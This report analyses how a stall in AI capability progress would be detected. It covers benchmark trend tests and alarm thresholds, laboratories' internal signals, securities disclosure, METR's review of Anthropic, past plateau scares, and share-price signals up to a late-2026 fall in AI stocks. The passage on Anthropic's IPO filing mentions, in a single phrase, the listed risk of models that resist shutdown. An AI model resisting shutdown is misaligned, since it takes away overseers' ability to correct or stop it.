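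The test therefore compared acceleration with steady growth and did not properly test for a plateau. It is still some evidence against a slowdown before April 2026. If progress had already been slowing, the upward-bending curves would have predicted scores that were too high, and the plain straight line would probably have predicted better, as it did for WeirdML. Validating the S-curve in the same way would be a better test than either the preprint or Epoch's report provides.

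### How quickly a test can find a change of pace

With real data, nobody knows the true date of a change, so the delay in detecting it is hard to measure. Ho and colleagues therefore used simulated data. In a typical run, they generated about 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty, with the pace of progress doubling at the start of 2027. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Then they estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one break, with the date of the break also inferred from the data. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

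With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

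This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data without any acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If a real acceleration occurred in 10 of 100 periods and the method caught every one, it would also give about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible changes that deserve a closer look.

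The method can also miss a change in pace. In the real benchmark data, it found a break in April 2024, but the pace rose 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold for a detection. Yet Epoch AI, using a longer series, also found that the pace nearly doubled at that date, from about 8 to about 15 ECI points a year, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024.

Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, but the size of the gap between the old and new trends gives a rough estimate of how long a slowdown would take to detect. In their units, capability normally rises by 0.55 a year. If that rate doubles, the new trend is about 0.14 above the old one after three months. A full stop opens an equal gap below the old trend, so it should take about as long to detect. Halving the rate removes only 0.275 a year, so the same gap takes six months to open. Since a doubling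 takes two to three months to detect, a halving should take roughly four to six.

Detecting a stall involves a further difficulty that didn't arise in the simulation. The method concentrates on frontier models, and an acceleration produces more of them. After a stall, nobody sets new records, so a line drawn through the record holders ends at the last one, with no flat part for the test to find. One remedy, which Epoch AI used as a check in its April report, is to carry the best score forward day by day. But the record will still rise slightly during a complete stall if laboratories keep releasing models of equal ability, because one of them will eventually score higher by luck.

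### A simple alarm on the ECI

A simple rule makes the delay easier to see. A line starts at o1's record score of 142.7, set on 17 December 2024, and rises 15 points a year. The alarm goes off whenever the best score so far is at least 3 points below the line.

If progress had stopped with o1, the record would have fallen 3 points behind, enough to trigger the alarm, after 3/15 of a year, or 2.4 months. The alarm would have taken 4.8 months if the pace had halved to 7.5 points a year, and 4 months if it had dropped to 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning training.

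Progress continued, but the alarm would still have indicated a stall. On Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026, it would first have sounded on 28 February 2025 and stopped a month later with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would have sounded again for six weeks that summer, and then continuously from late August to 11 December. In mid-November, the record was 6.1 points below the line, equivalent to almost five months of progress.

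Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day. By 5 February 2026 the shortfall was 3.5 points, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 167, cutting it to 1.4. Over the whole period the record rose by about 14 points a year, so the alarm was false.

Release timing caused much of the trouble. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. But o1 led for a little over three months, longer than the 2.4 months that the rule allows. A higher threshold prevents such false alarms at the cost of a longer delay:

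| Alarm threshold | Delay after a full stop | Delay after a halving | Share of days in false alarm, December 2024 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 56% |
| 5 points | 4 months | 8 months | 8% |
| 6.5 points | 5.2 months | 10.4 months | none |

The last row benefits from hindsight, because 6.5 is just above the largest false shortfall in these data. Someone choosing a threshold in 2024 couldn't have known that number, and a longer future gap between releases could exceed it.

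Revisions to the index are a smaller problem, but they still matter. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's scores put GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9 instead of 156.2, which makes the February shortfall 3.9 points instead of 3.5. Claude Fable 5's score changed more, from 161.0 to 162.5. The earlier edition ranked it just below GPT-5.5 Pro, so only the revised scores show a new record in June 2026.

The rule also rests on a single starting point, so it is an illustration and not a serious test. On its release date, o1 was 1.6 points above the trend that Epoch AI later fitted to all the record-setting reasoning models. Starting a line from an unusually good model makes later models look worse. Against Epoch's line, which starts lower and rises 14 points a year, the shortfall in mid-November 2025 was 3.7 points instead of 6.1.

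Epoch adds a band around its line that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. For 1 January 2027, the line is at 170 and the band runs from 166 to 176. The band is a better guide than a fixed threshold because it accounts for both errors in the scores and the scatter of models around the trend. However, a model at the bottom of the band would be more than three months behind the trend without counting as unusual.

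### Jumps that look like stalls afterwards

A single strong model can distort these tests, first by suggesting an acceleration and then by making the normal progress that follows look like a stall. For example, Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. But outside estimates of its score on the public index put it roughly on trend.

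The two results are not fully independent, because the outside estimates are converted from Anthropic's own scores. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the public one. The size of the jump also depends on where the trend breaks. Anthropic calculated that its pace had risen 1.9-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6.

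Todd considers four explanations. The score may be a fluke, or Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model may have learned general skills that will keep speeding up progress on long tasks, or AI may already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. A company can't make a jump of that size every two months, and a large training run brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later.

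Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos was announced, was back on the old trend on Anthropic's index. That fits the explanation based on size, though one model is not enough evidence to settle the question.

At 15 points a year, six months of progress is 7.5 points. If a laboratory gains that much in two months, when the trend would have given 2.5 points, its new model is 5 points ahead. If later models return to the old trend line, the record stays flat for four months, until the line catches up. An alarm that takes the new model as its starting point will go off after 2.4 months, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. If later models instead keep improving from the new level, there will be no flat stretch.

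The same question now arises for the models of November 2026. A record of 173 is almost 5 points above Epoch's line for that month, though still inside the 90% band. (Epoch drew the line before it changed its method, so the comparison is rough.) If the next models return to the line, nobody will set a new record until about late March 2027, and people could easily mistake that gap for a plateau. But if progress did stop in November, the record would look the same until then. It would not fall 3 points below the line until early June, more than six months after the stall began.

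## How laboratories, users and the press would learn of a stall

If progress stopped in November 2026, an alarm based on public scores would not detect it until about June 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic would know much sooner about their own models, because they can see how their next training runs are going.

### What developers see first

Before a large training run, a laboratory trains a series of small models, fits a scaling law to their losses and uses it to predict the large model's loss. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Once the large run starts, staff compare its loss with the predicted curve every day and can see a serious shortfall within weeks.

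The gap between a model's predicted and actual loss can be tiny, and outsiders would never see either number. The corrected formula for pre-training predicts a loss of 1.886 for a model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute. If the model reaches only 1.900, it matches the prediction for 36 times Chinchilla's compute, so almost two-thirds of its compute has brought no improvement.

Staff would first suspect a mistake, since a software bug or a bad batch of data can produce the same shortfall. Ruling these out takes more runs and probably several weeks. Trouble in reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because laboratories have no equally reliable formula for predicting its results. One sign would be a model that keeps improving on its practice problems while its scores on other internal tests stay flat.

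Internal tests can mislead too. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports Anthropic's warning that some capabilities may emerge during training and go undetected until after release. A laboratory could therefore wrongly conclude that its own models had stopped improving.

A stall at the frontier means that every leading laboratory has stopped improving its models, but staff at one laboratory can't see a competitor's loss curves. Someone at Anthropic whose training run failed in January wouldn't know whether OpenAI's had failed as well. Researchers who change jobs might work it out, as might outside evaluators with access to several companies.

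Laboratories have a head start of at least a few months over the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased on 5 November. By then, staff had been able to study the first finished model for more than three months.

### What a laboratory must disclose

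The laws written for frontier AI would do little to reveal a stall. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but a lack of improvement in a laboratory's models isn't a safety incident. METR's guide for laboratory staff covers SB 53 along with New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice.

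Securities law comes closer to requiring laboratories to disclose a stall. A private company can't lie to its investors, but it doesn't have to publish regular accounts. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the material risks in its prospectus and then file quarterly and annual reports. These reports must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect revenue or costs. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in late October 2026 and planned to list its shares in November.

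A listed company still doesn't have to announce a failed training run the day it happens. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that an omission makes misleading. Executives who knew that returns from scaling had collapsed could decline to comment, but they would take a serious legal risk if they told investors that scaling was working as well as ever. They also couldn't use what they knew to sell their own shares or tip off favoured investors.

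A newly listed company has 45 days after a quarter ends to file its report. If staff confirmed a stall on the first day of a quarter, investors might not read about it for four and a half months, which is not much faster than a good statistical test.

A stock market listing matters more for Anthropic than for Google or Microsoft. Those two businesses are so large that their managers could reasonably judge a disappointing model immaterial, whereas Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027, so it would remain free of a public company's disclosure rules for longer.

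The risks in Anthropic's IPO prospectus range from models that resist shutdown to theft of trade secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but those most relevant to a stall are commercial. Anthropic warns that its advantage over other models may narrow, and that its safety measures could slow its gains relative to less careful competitors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth could strain the company's cash and raise the risk of default, because customers mostly pay by use while many infrastructure costs are fixed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without this.

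According to the filing, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If new models stopped being better, customers would have less reason to switch and this share should fall. It would be a weak signal of a stall, since customers also switch for lower prices and Anthropic can withdraw old models, but a listed company might publish the figure regularly.

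Total revenue is a worse indicator. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, when revenue was $16.8 billion. (Even 45% a quarter is more than fourfold growth a year.) thezvi attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, stronger competition, customers' worries about data retention and perhaps the season. Revenue also depends on individual customers. Two of them, without long-term contracts, provided nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). METR was inside the company during the third quarter and found the opposite of a stall, so inferring one from that quarter's figures would have been badly wrong.

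### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR's researchers interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff and examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and forecasts for a future model. No outsider is known to have had better evidence of whether a leading laboratory was about to stall.

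METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled on well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived, and thezvi quotes METR as saying "we are not confident in our current assessment".

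Outsiders can't check this finding. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, although they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

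Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a sensible reason to hide the causes of an acceleration, and a company would have different but equally strong reasons to hide the causes of a stall.

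The interviews and surveys are the weakest part of the evidence. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. These self-reports are probably far too high. If they were accurate and progress had only doubled, that would suggest very steep diminishing returns. In METR's experiment with software developers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) thinks developers probably do work faster with newer tools, but calls its later data very weak evidence of how much, because a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour had affected who took part and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't time their tasks reliably.

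METR's conclusions are more credible because it has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thinks Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

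The acceleration surprised well-informed outsiders. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that much harder to argue. If outsiders can fail to notice for months that the pace inside a laboratory has doubled, they can also fail to notice that it has halved.

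METR's assessment is reasonable evidence against a stall at Anthropic before late 2027. However, it covers only one company and does not extend to 2028, when money and training text may become scarcer.

### Why users notice so little

Most people ask for things that AI models can already do, which hides progress. METR's formula for time horizons illustrates this. With β at 0.6, as in the earlier example, success rates on a short and a long task change as follows.

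| Model's time horizon | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 92% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 97% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 99% | 77% |

Someone who gives a model forty 15-minute tasks a month would see about three fail each month with the first model, about one with the second, and about one every three months with the third. If progress stopped at the second model, this person could easily take most of a year to notice. Someone with 16-hour tasks would notice much sooner, because half of those tasks would keep failing instead of a quarter. But few people delegate such long tasks, partly because they fail so often.

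Customers already behave as though much of their work doesn't need the best model. Vercel, a platform for software developers, found that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Epoch estimates that they are about four months behind closed models. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform. Customers who have moved to an open model for routine work wouldn't notice a stall at the frontier until the open models had caught up and stopped improving too.

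Products would also keep improving during a stall. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. A customer who can run a model 34 times for what one run used to cost will feel that AI has improved, even if the model is no more capable. Better memory, faster answers and connections to other software also make AI seem better.

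People also find it hard to judge what AI does for their work. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because people can use AI to quickly finish many tasks that weren't worth doing before. A worker might produce ten charts in the time one used to take, when the team needed only two. That feels like a tenfold gain, but the eight extra charts add little value. This feeling of greater productivity could keep growing during a stall, as people found more such tasks.

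Tests on real work avoid some of these problems. In the trial mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI published on 17 November 2026, Kelly Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two leaders on the ECI, so models can still improve on this test, unlike on a saturated benchmark.

The result measures capability on one day, so it can't show whether progress has slowed. A pass mark also hides any improvement below it. A model that went from producing useless drafts to producing drafts that needed an hour of corrections would fail both times. The trial would be a good way to detect a stall if Epoch repeated it every few months with similar tasks and published graded results. But it would still cover only a research institute's work, and the judges would have to avoid raising their standards as they got used to better models.

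### GPT-4's year at the top

The S-curve forecast from Wharton researchers was a recent false alarm with a mostly academic audience. Three earlier ones reached many more people.

The first claims of a plateau came while GPT-4 led the field, from March 2023 to March 2024. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the era of ever larger models was ending and that improvements would come in other ways. That October, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were reasons to think the technology had reached a plateau, and that he didn't expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4. The main evidence was that months were passing without anyone releasing a better model.

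Many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. A test published in July 2023 seemed to confirm this, but it showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither could really do the task.

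The flat stretch was real, at least in public scores. It happened because OpenAI had been well ahead of its competitors and spent the rest of 2023 making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of replacing it. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released on 4 March 2024, narrowly passed GPT-4, and by December o1 had raised the ECI record by another 16 points. Gates was giving his own view and acknowledged that people at OpenAI expected GPT-5 to be significantly better. He could not tell from the public record whether progress had stalled or the next large model had simply not arrived yet.

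### Orion

The second warning of a stall came from inside the laboratories. On 9 November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees thought Orion wasn't reliably better at tasks such as programming. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble.

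These reports were better evidence than any offered in 2023, because they came from people who had seen the results. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued and that researchers were looking for the next thing to scale. Altman replied to the reports on social media with "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that he had seen several supposed barriers overcome and expected scaling to continue, but couldn't be certain.

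Many people took the reports as proof that AI progress was ending. Analysts asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about this on the 20 November earnings call, and he said that pre-training was still scaling and that developers now had two more ways to use compute.

The reports were accurate about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, 110 days after The Information's article, and its ECI score was 11.4 points above the original GPT-4's. The former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy put its pre-training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. That gain was disappointing, because a tenfold increase in compute usually adds 15 points, and two years of better methods should have added more.

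Many readers nevertheless drew the wrong conclusion. The full version of o1 set its ECI record less than six weeks after the first article, and OpenAI announced its successor, o3, three days later. Sutskever was talking about pre-training and Altman about AI progress as a whole, so both could be right. The press had learned of a real problem more than three months before the public could test the model, but the leaks were about one method while another was taking over.

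If staff at several laboratories leaked that large training runs were ending with higher loss than predicted, that would probably be the earliest good public evidence of a stall. Readers would then need to know whether reinforcement learning and other methods were failing too.

### August 2025

The third alarm came from a product release, a business survey and a drop in share prices. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had spent months raising expectations. The model set a record on the ECI, but the software that was supposed to send each question to a suitable version of it failed for part of the first day, so many people got worse answers. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, an older model whose style many users liked, then brought it back for paying customers after protests.

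Later that month, the press picked up a report from Project NANDA, a research group at MIT, claiming that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The group had interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from business leaders and reviewed more than 300 public projects. The 95% figure was based on custom-built tools, which about 60% of organisations had evaluated, 20% had piloted and 5% had put into regular use with a measurable effect.

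By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5% out of 20%), so 75% failed, not 95%. General chatbots did better still, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. The researchers blamed the failures mainly on tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into existing work. They collected their data between January and June, before GPT-5 came out, so the study couldn't show anything about that model. It was decent evidence that companies found AI hard to use, but not that models had stopped improving.

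On 19 August, the Nasdaq Composite index fell about 1.5%, Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir more than 9%. News reports linked the fall to the NANDA study and to Altman's remark a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. Investors were also waiting for a speech on interest rates, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to AI. By early September the Nasdaq was at a new record, and in late October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

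This episode therefore doesn't qualify as a disillusionment phase, but it shows how separate disappointments can seem to confirm one another. A bad launch, a study of office software and a falling share price had different causes, but together they seemed to discredit the technology. The ECI record also stayed nearly flat that autumn, so anyone who checked the scores would have found apparent support for the pessimists.

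### What the sceptics got right

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of large language models, took part in all three debates. He published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. For 2024 he predicted that several companies would have models at GPT-4's level and fight a price war, that GPT-5 would be late or disappointing, and that nobody would solve hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently. This was a good forecast. GPT-5 didn't arrive until August 2025, prices fell sharply, and models still hallucinate.

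Marcus was also right that enlarging pre-training alone would bring disappointing returns for a while, and he said so when many people in the industry disagreed. But he mistakenly treated this as evidence that progress in general was near its limit. He saw the Orion reports as confirmation of diminishing returns when reasoning models were already improving quickly. He can fairly reply that reasoning training and software tools were new ingredients, not just more scaling. That defends his view of pre-training, but anyone who had used that view to predict what AI could do in 2026 would have been far too pessimistic.

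Part of Marcus's criticism of METR's time horizons has held up better. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the care METR had put into its tasks but objected to measuring their difficulty by how long people take. He also mocked a spring 2025 forecast that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. On METR's software tasks, the trend sped up, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The forecast about messy work in general looks much weaker. Time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software, and in November 2026 the best models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

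Marcus has since turned to Anthropic's finances. He sees no chance that the company will meet its projections, while thezvi considers them modest in many ways and has offered to bet on them at suitable odds. Anthropic's quarterly reports will show who is right, but Marcus could be right about the projections even if the models keep improving.

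## How financial markets would learn, and the fall in AI shares of late 2026

Share prices react to news within minutes, while a statistical test of capability needs months of data. Investors could therefore respond to a stall long before anyone had shown it was happening, but they could just as easily respond when no stall had occurred.

### What a share price assumes about capability

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. To value it, an investor forecasts the cash the company will have left over each year and discounts each amount, because money that arrives later is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 12%, $112 next year is worth $100 now. In general:

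value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

C₁, C₂ and so on are the yearly amounts of cash, and r is the discount rate. For an AI developer, these amounts depend mostly on how fast revenue grows, and much of that growth has to come from work that current models can't do well. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from models less than six months old. Anyone who pays a high price for such a company is betting that its models will keep improving, even if they don't follow benchmark results.

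Suppose an imaginary developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and keeps 30% of it as cash. That margin is generous, since OpenAI loses money. Investors discount at 12% and expect growth of 4% a year from the sixth year on. The table shows what the company is worth under three forecasts for the first five years.

| Revenue growth in years 1 to 5 | Revenue in year 5 | Value today | Loss of value |
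|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | $380 billion | $1,036 billion | |
| 50% for two years, then 20% | $194 billion | $570 billion | 45% |
| 20% a year | $124 billion | $368 billion | 64% |

Current revenue is $50 billion in every row. If investors became convinced of the last forecast, the company would lose almost two-thirds of its value before reporting a bad quarter. About four-fifths of the value in the first row comes from cash earned after year five, so a stall would remove nearly half the company's value even if customers didn't notice it for two years.

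Investors consider several forecasts at once and change how likely they think each one is. Suppose they give the last row a 10% chance and the first row a 90% chance, then change these to 30% and 70%. The company's value falls by 14%, from $969 billion to $836 billion. If they were instead certain of the first row and the discount rate rose from 12% to 13%, the value would fall by 13%. The share price alone can't show which of these happened. This matters for late 2026 because interest rates were rising then.

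Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. A company with data centres worth $100 billion and debts of $70 billion has $30 billion left for its shareholders. If the data centres lose a fifth of their value, the company still owes $70 billion, and the shareholders' stake falls by two-thirds, to $10 billion. Shares in companies that borrow to build data centres should therefore fall further than their customers' shares on the same news.

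### Capital spending and revenue

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the computing power that AI developers use. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to a Financial Times count. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their guidance at three dates: at least $640 billion in January, $720 billion to $745 billion in July, and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

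The two largest independent developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, together earn about a sixth of what the four companies are spending. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

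Auditors have checked hardly any of these numbers. In the United States they audit a company's annual accounts but normally not its quarterly results, and guidance is only a statement of intent. OpenAI's figure is the least reliable, because it comes from people familiar with the matter and isn't an accounting measure. The company adds its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so one busy month can raise the total considerably. At the end of September, Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion from unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief later put it close to $50 billion for the same date.

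Comparing a year's capex with a year's revenue also makes the position look worse than it is, because the equipment lasts for years. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and networking with useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres that last from seven to 40. If all four companies divide their money this way and the buildings last 20 years on average, $730 billion of capex means depreciation of about $92 billion a year (730 × 0.65 ÷ 6, plus 730 × 0.35 ÷ 20). The four also have many customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion and Amazon's cloud business grew 39% to $46 billion.

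Each further year of spending adds another $92 billion or more, and revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and research. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Their free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capex) was $62 billion over the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year before. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. The companies can't increase spending much further without raising money from outside, so the opinions of lenders and shareholders now directly affect how much computing power gets built.

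### What investors would watch

Several prices and plans would probably move if models stopped improving, but each of them also moves for other reasons.

| Signal | Likely effect of a stall | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance | Companies cut their plans for the next year | Late deliveries, permits, the cost of loans |
| Chip orders | Buyers postpone the next generation of chips | Export rules, shortages of memory |
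| Rental price of chips | Falls as developers give up capacity for training | New chips that make old ones less attractive |
| Bond yields of data-centre firms | Rise as lenders doubt that tenants will renew | General interest rates, the firm's other debts |
| Token prices of the best models | Fall towards the prices of open models | Cheaper hardware and more efficient methods |

Microsoft's October guidance is an example of the difficulty. The company cut its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion, which could look like a loss of confidence, but it said it couldn't spend the money because other firms had been late in delivering capacity.

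Chip orders and long leases respond slowly to a stall because buyers commit years ahead. Alphabet alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September. Chip rental prices should respond faster where customers rent by the hour or the month, but even they would understate a stall, since developers would still need chips to run their existing models.

Token prices have been falling for years while models improved, so a further fall wouldn't show that progress had stalled. The premium that customers pay for the best closed models over open ones is more informative. In October, according to an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 to $2 per million input tokens for some models, while comparable Chinese open models cost 6 to 12 cents. If the best closed models stopped improving and open models caught up, few customers would keep paying ten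 times as much for the same ability.

The same column describes how falling token prices could end the data-centre boom even without a stall. If prices drop by 90%, customers must buy ten times as many tokens to keep revenue level. According to the column, chipmakers have coped with prices that fell 30% a year, but falls of more than 50% led to factory closures and bankruptcies. Its forecast is that small models on phones and laptops will take over much of the work. The arithmetic is right, but demand for tokens has so far grown fast enough to raise developers' revenue despite several steep price cuts.

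### DeepSeek and Nvidia in January 2025

Investors have already had one large scare over AI capability, and it was about models being too cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek said the final training run of its base model had cost less than $6 million in chip time. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

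Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. In terms of the valuation example, they cut their forecast of Nvidia's revenue because models were improving faster per dollar than expected. A stall would also hurt Nvidia, but because models were improving more slowly than expected, and its share price would move in much the same way in both cases.

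The fear was wrong, or at least premature. The $6 million figure excluded research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon had announced plans for much higher capital spending in 2025 than in 2024, and by the end of June Nvidia's shares were at a record high. Cheaper models made more uses worthwhile, and total demand for chips rose.

DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December 2024, a month before the crash, and had released R1 a week before it. Professional investors had strong reasons to read these documents, yet the price hardly moved until the story became popular. If the first sign of a stall appeared in a technical report, the market might well overlook it for weeks too.

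### From the October record to December

The Nasdaq composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached its record high on 6 October 2026. Shares in firms that borrow to build data centres were among the first to fall. Shares in CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud (a company that rents out AI chips), fell 23.6% in one week of October, and some of its bonds traded at levels typical of distressed companies, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*.

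The large companies' shares fell next, when the companies published their results. Business Standard reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost $900 billion of market value on 29 October, and that Alphabet fell 13% in a single session. The selling became widespread on 5 November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq composite fell 5.5% that day, Nvidia 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%.

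| Date (2026) | Nasdaq composite at close | Distance below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 27,600 | |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

(The first figure is an inference from Stanciuc's statement that the 5 November close was 11.9% below the record. Finanzen.net's *Schwacher Handel in New York* (2026) gives the year's high as 27,723, which is probably the highest point within a day.)

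Some coverage of the worst week gives the Nasdaq's loss for the week as 5.3%, but the index lost that much on Friday 20 November alone and 10% over the week. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026) lists a fall of 1,261 points that day, from 23,879, and of 2,519 points over the week. The AFP report in the Daily Sabah also gives Friday's loss as 5.28%.

Chipmakers fared much worse than the index. Nvidia closed at $125.84 on 20 November, down from about $243 in early October, and its weekly loss of almost 23% was the largest since 2008, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). On 25 November, the Philadelphia index of chip shares was more than 43% below its June record, CNA (2026) reported. Alphabet was about 35% below its midyear level, and CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%.

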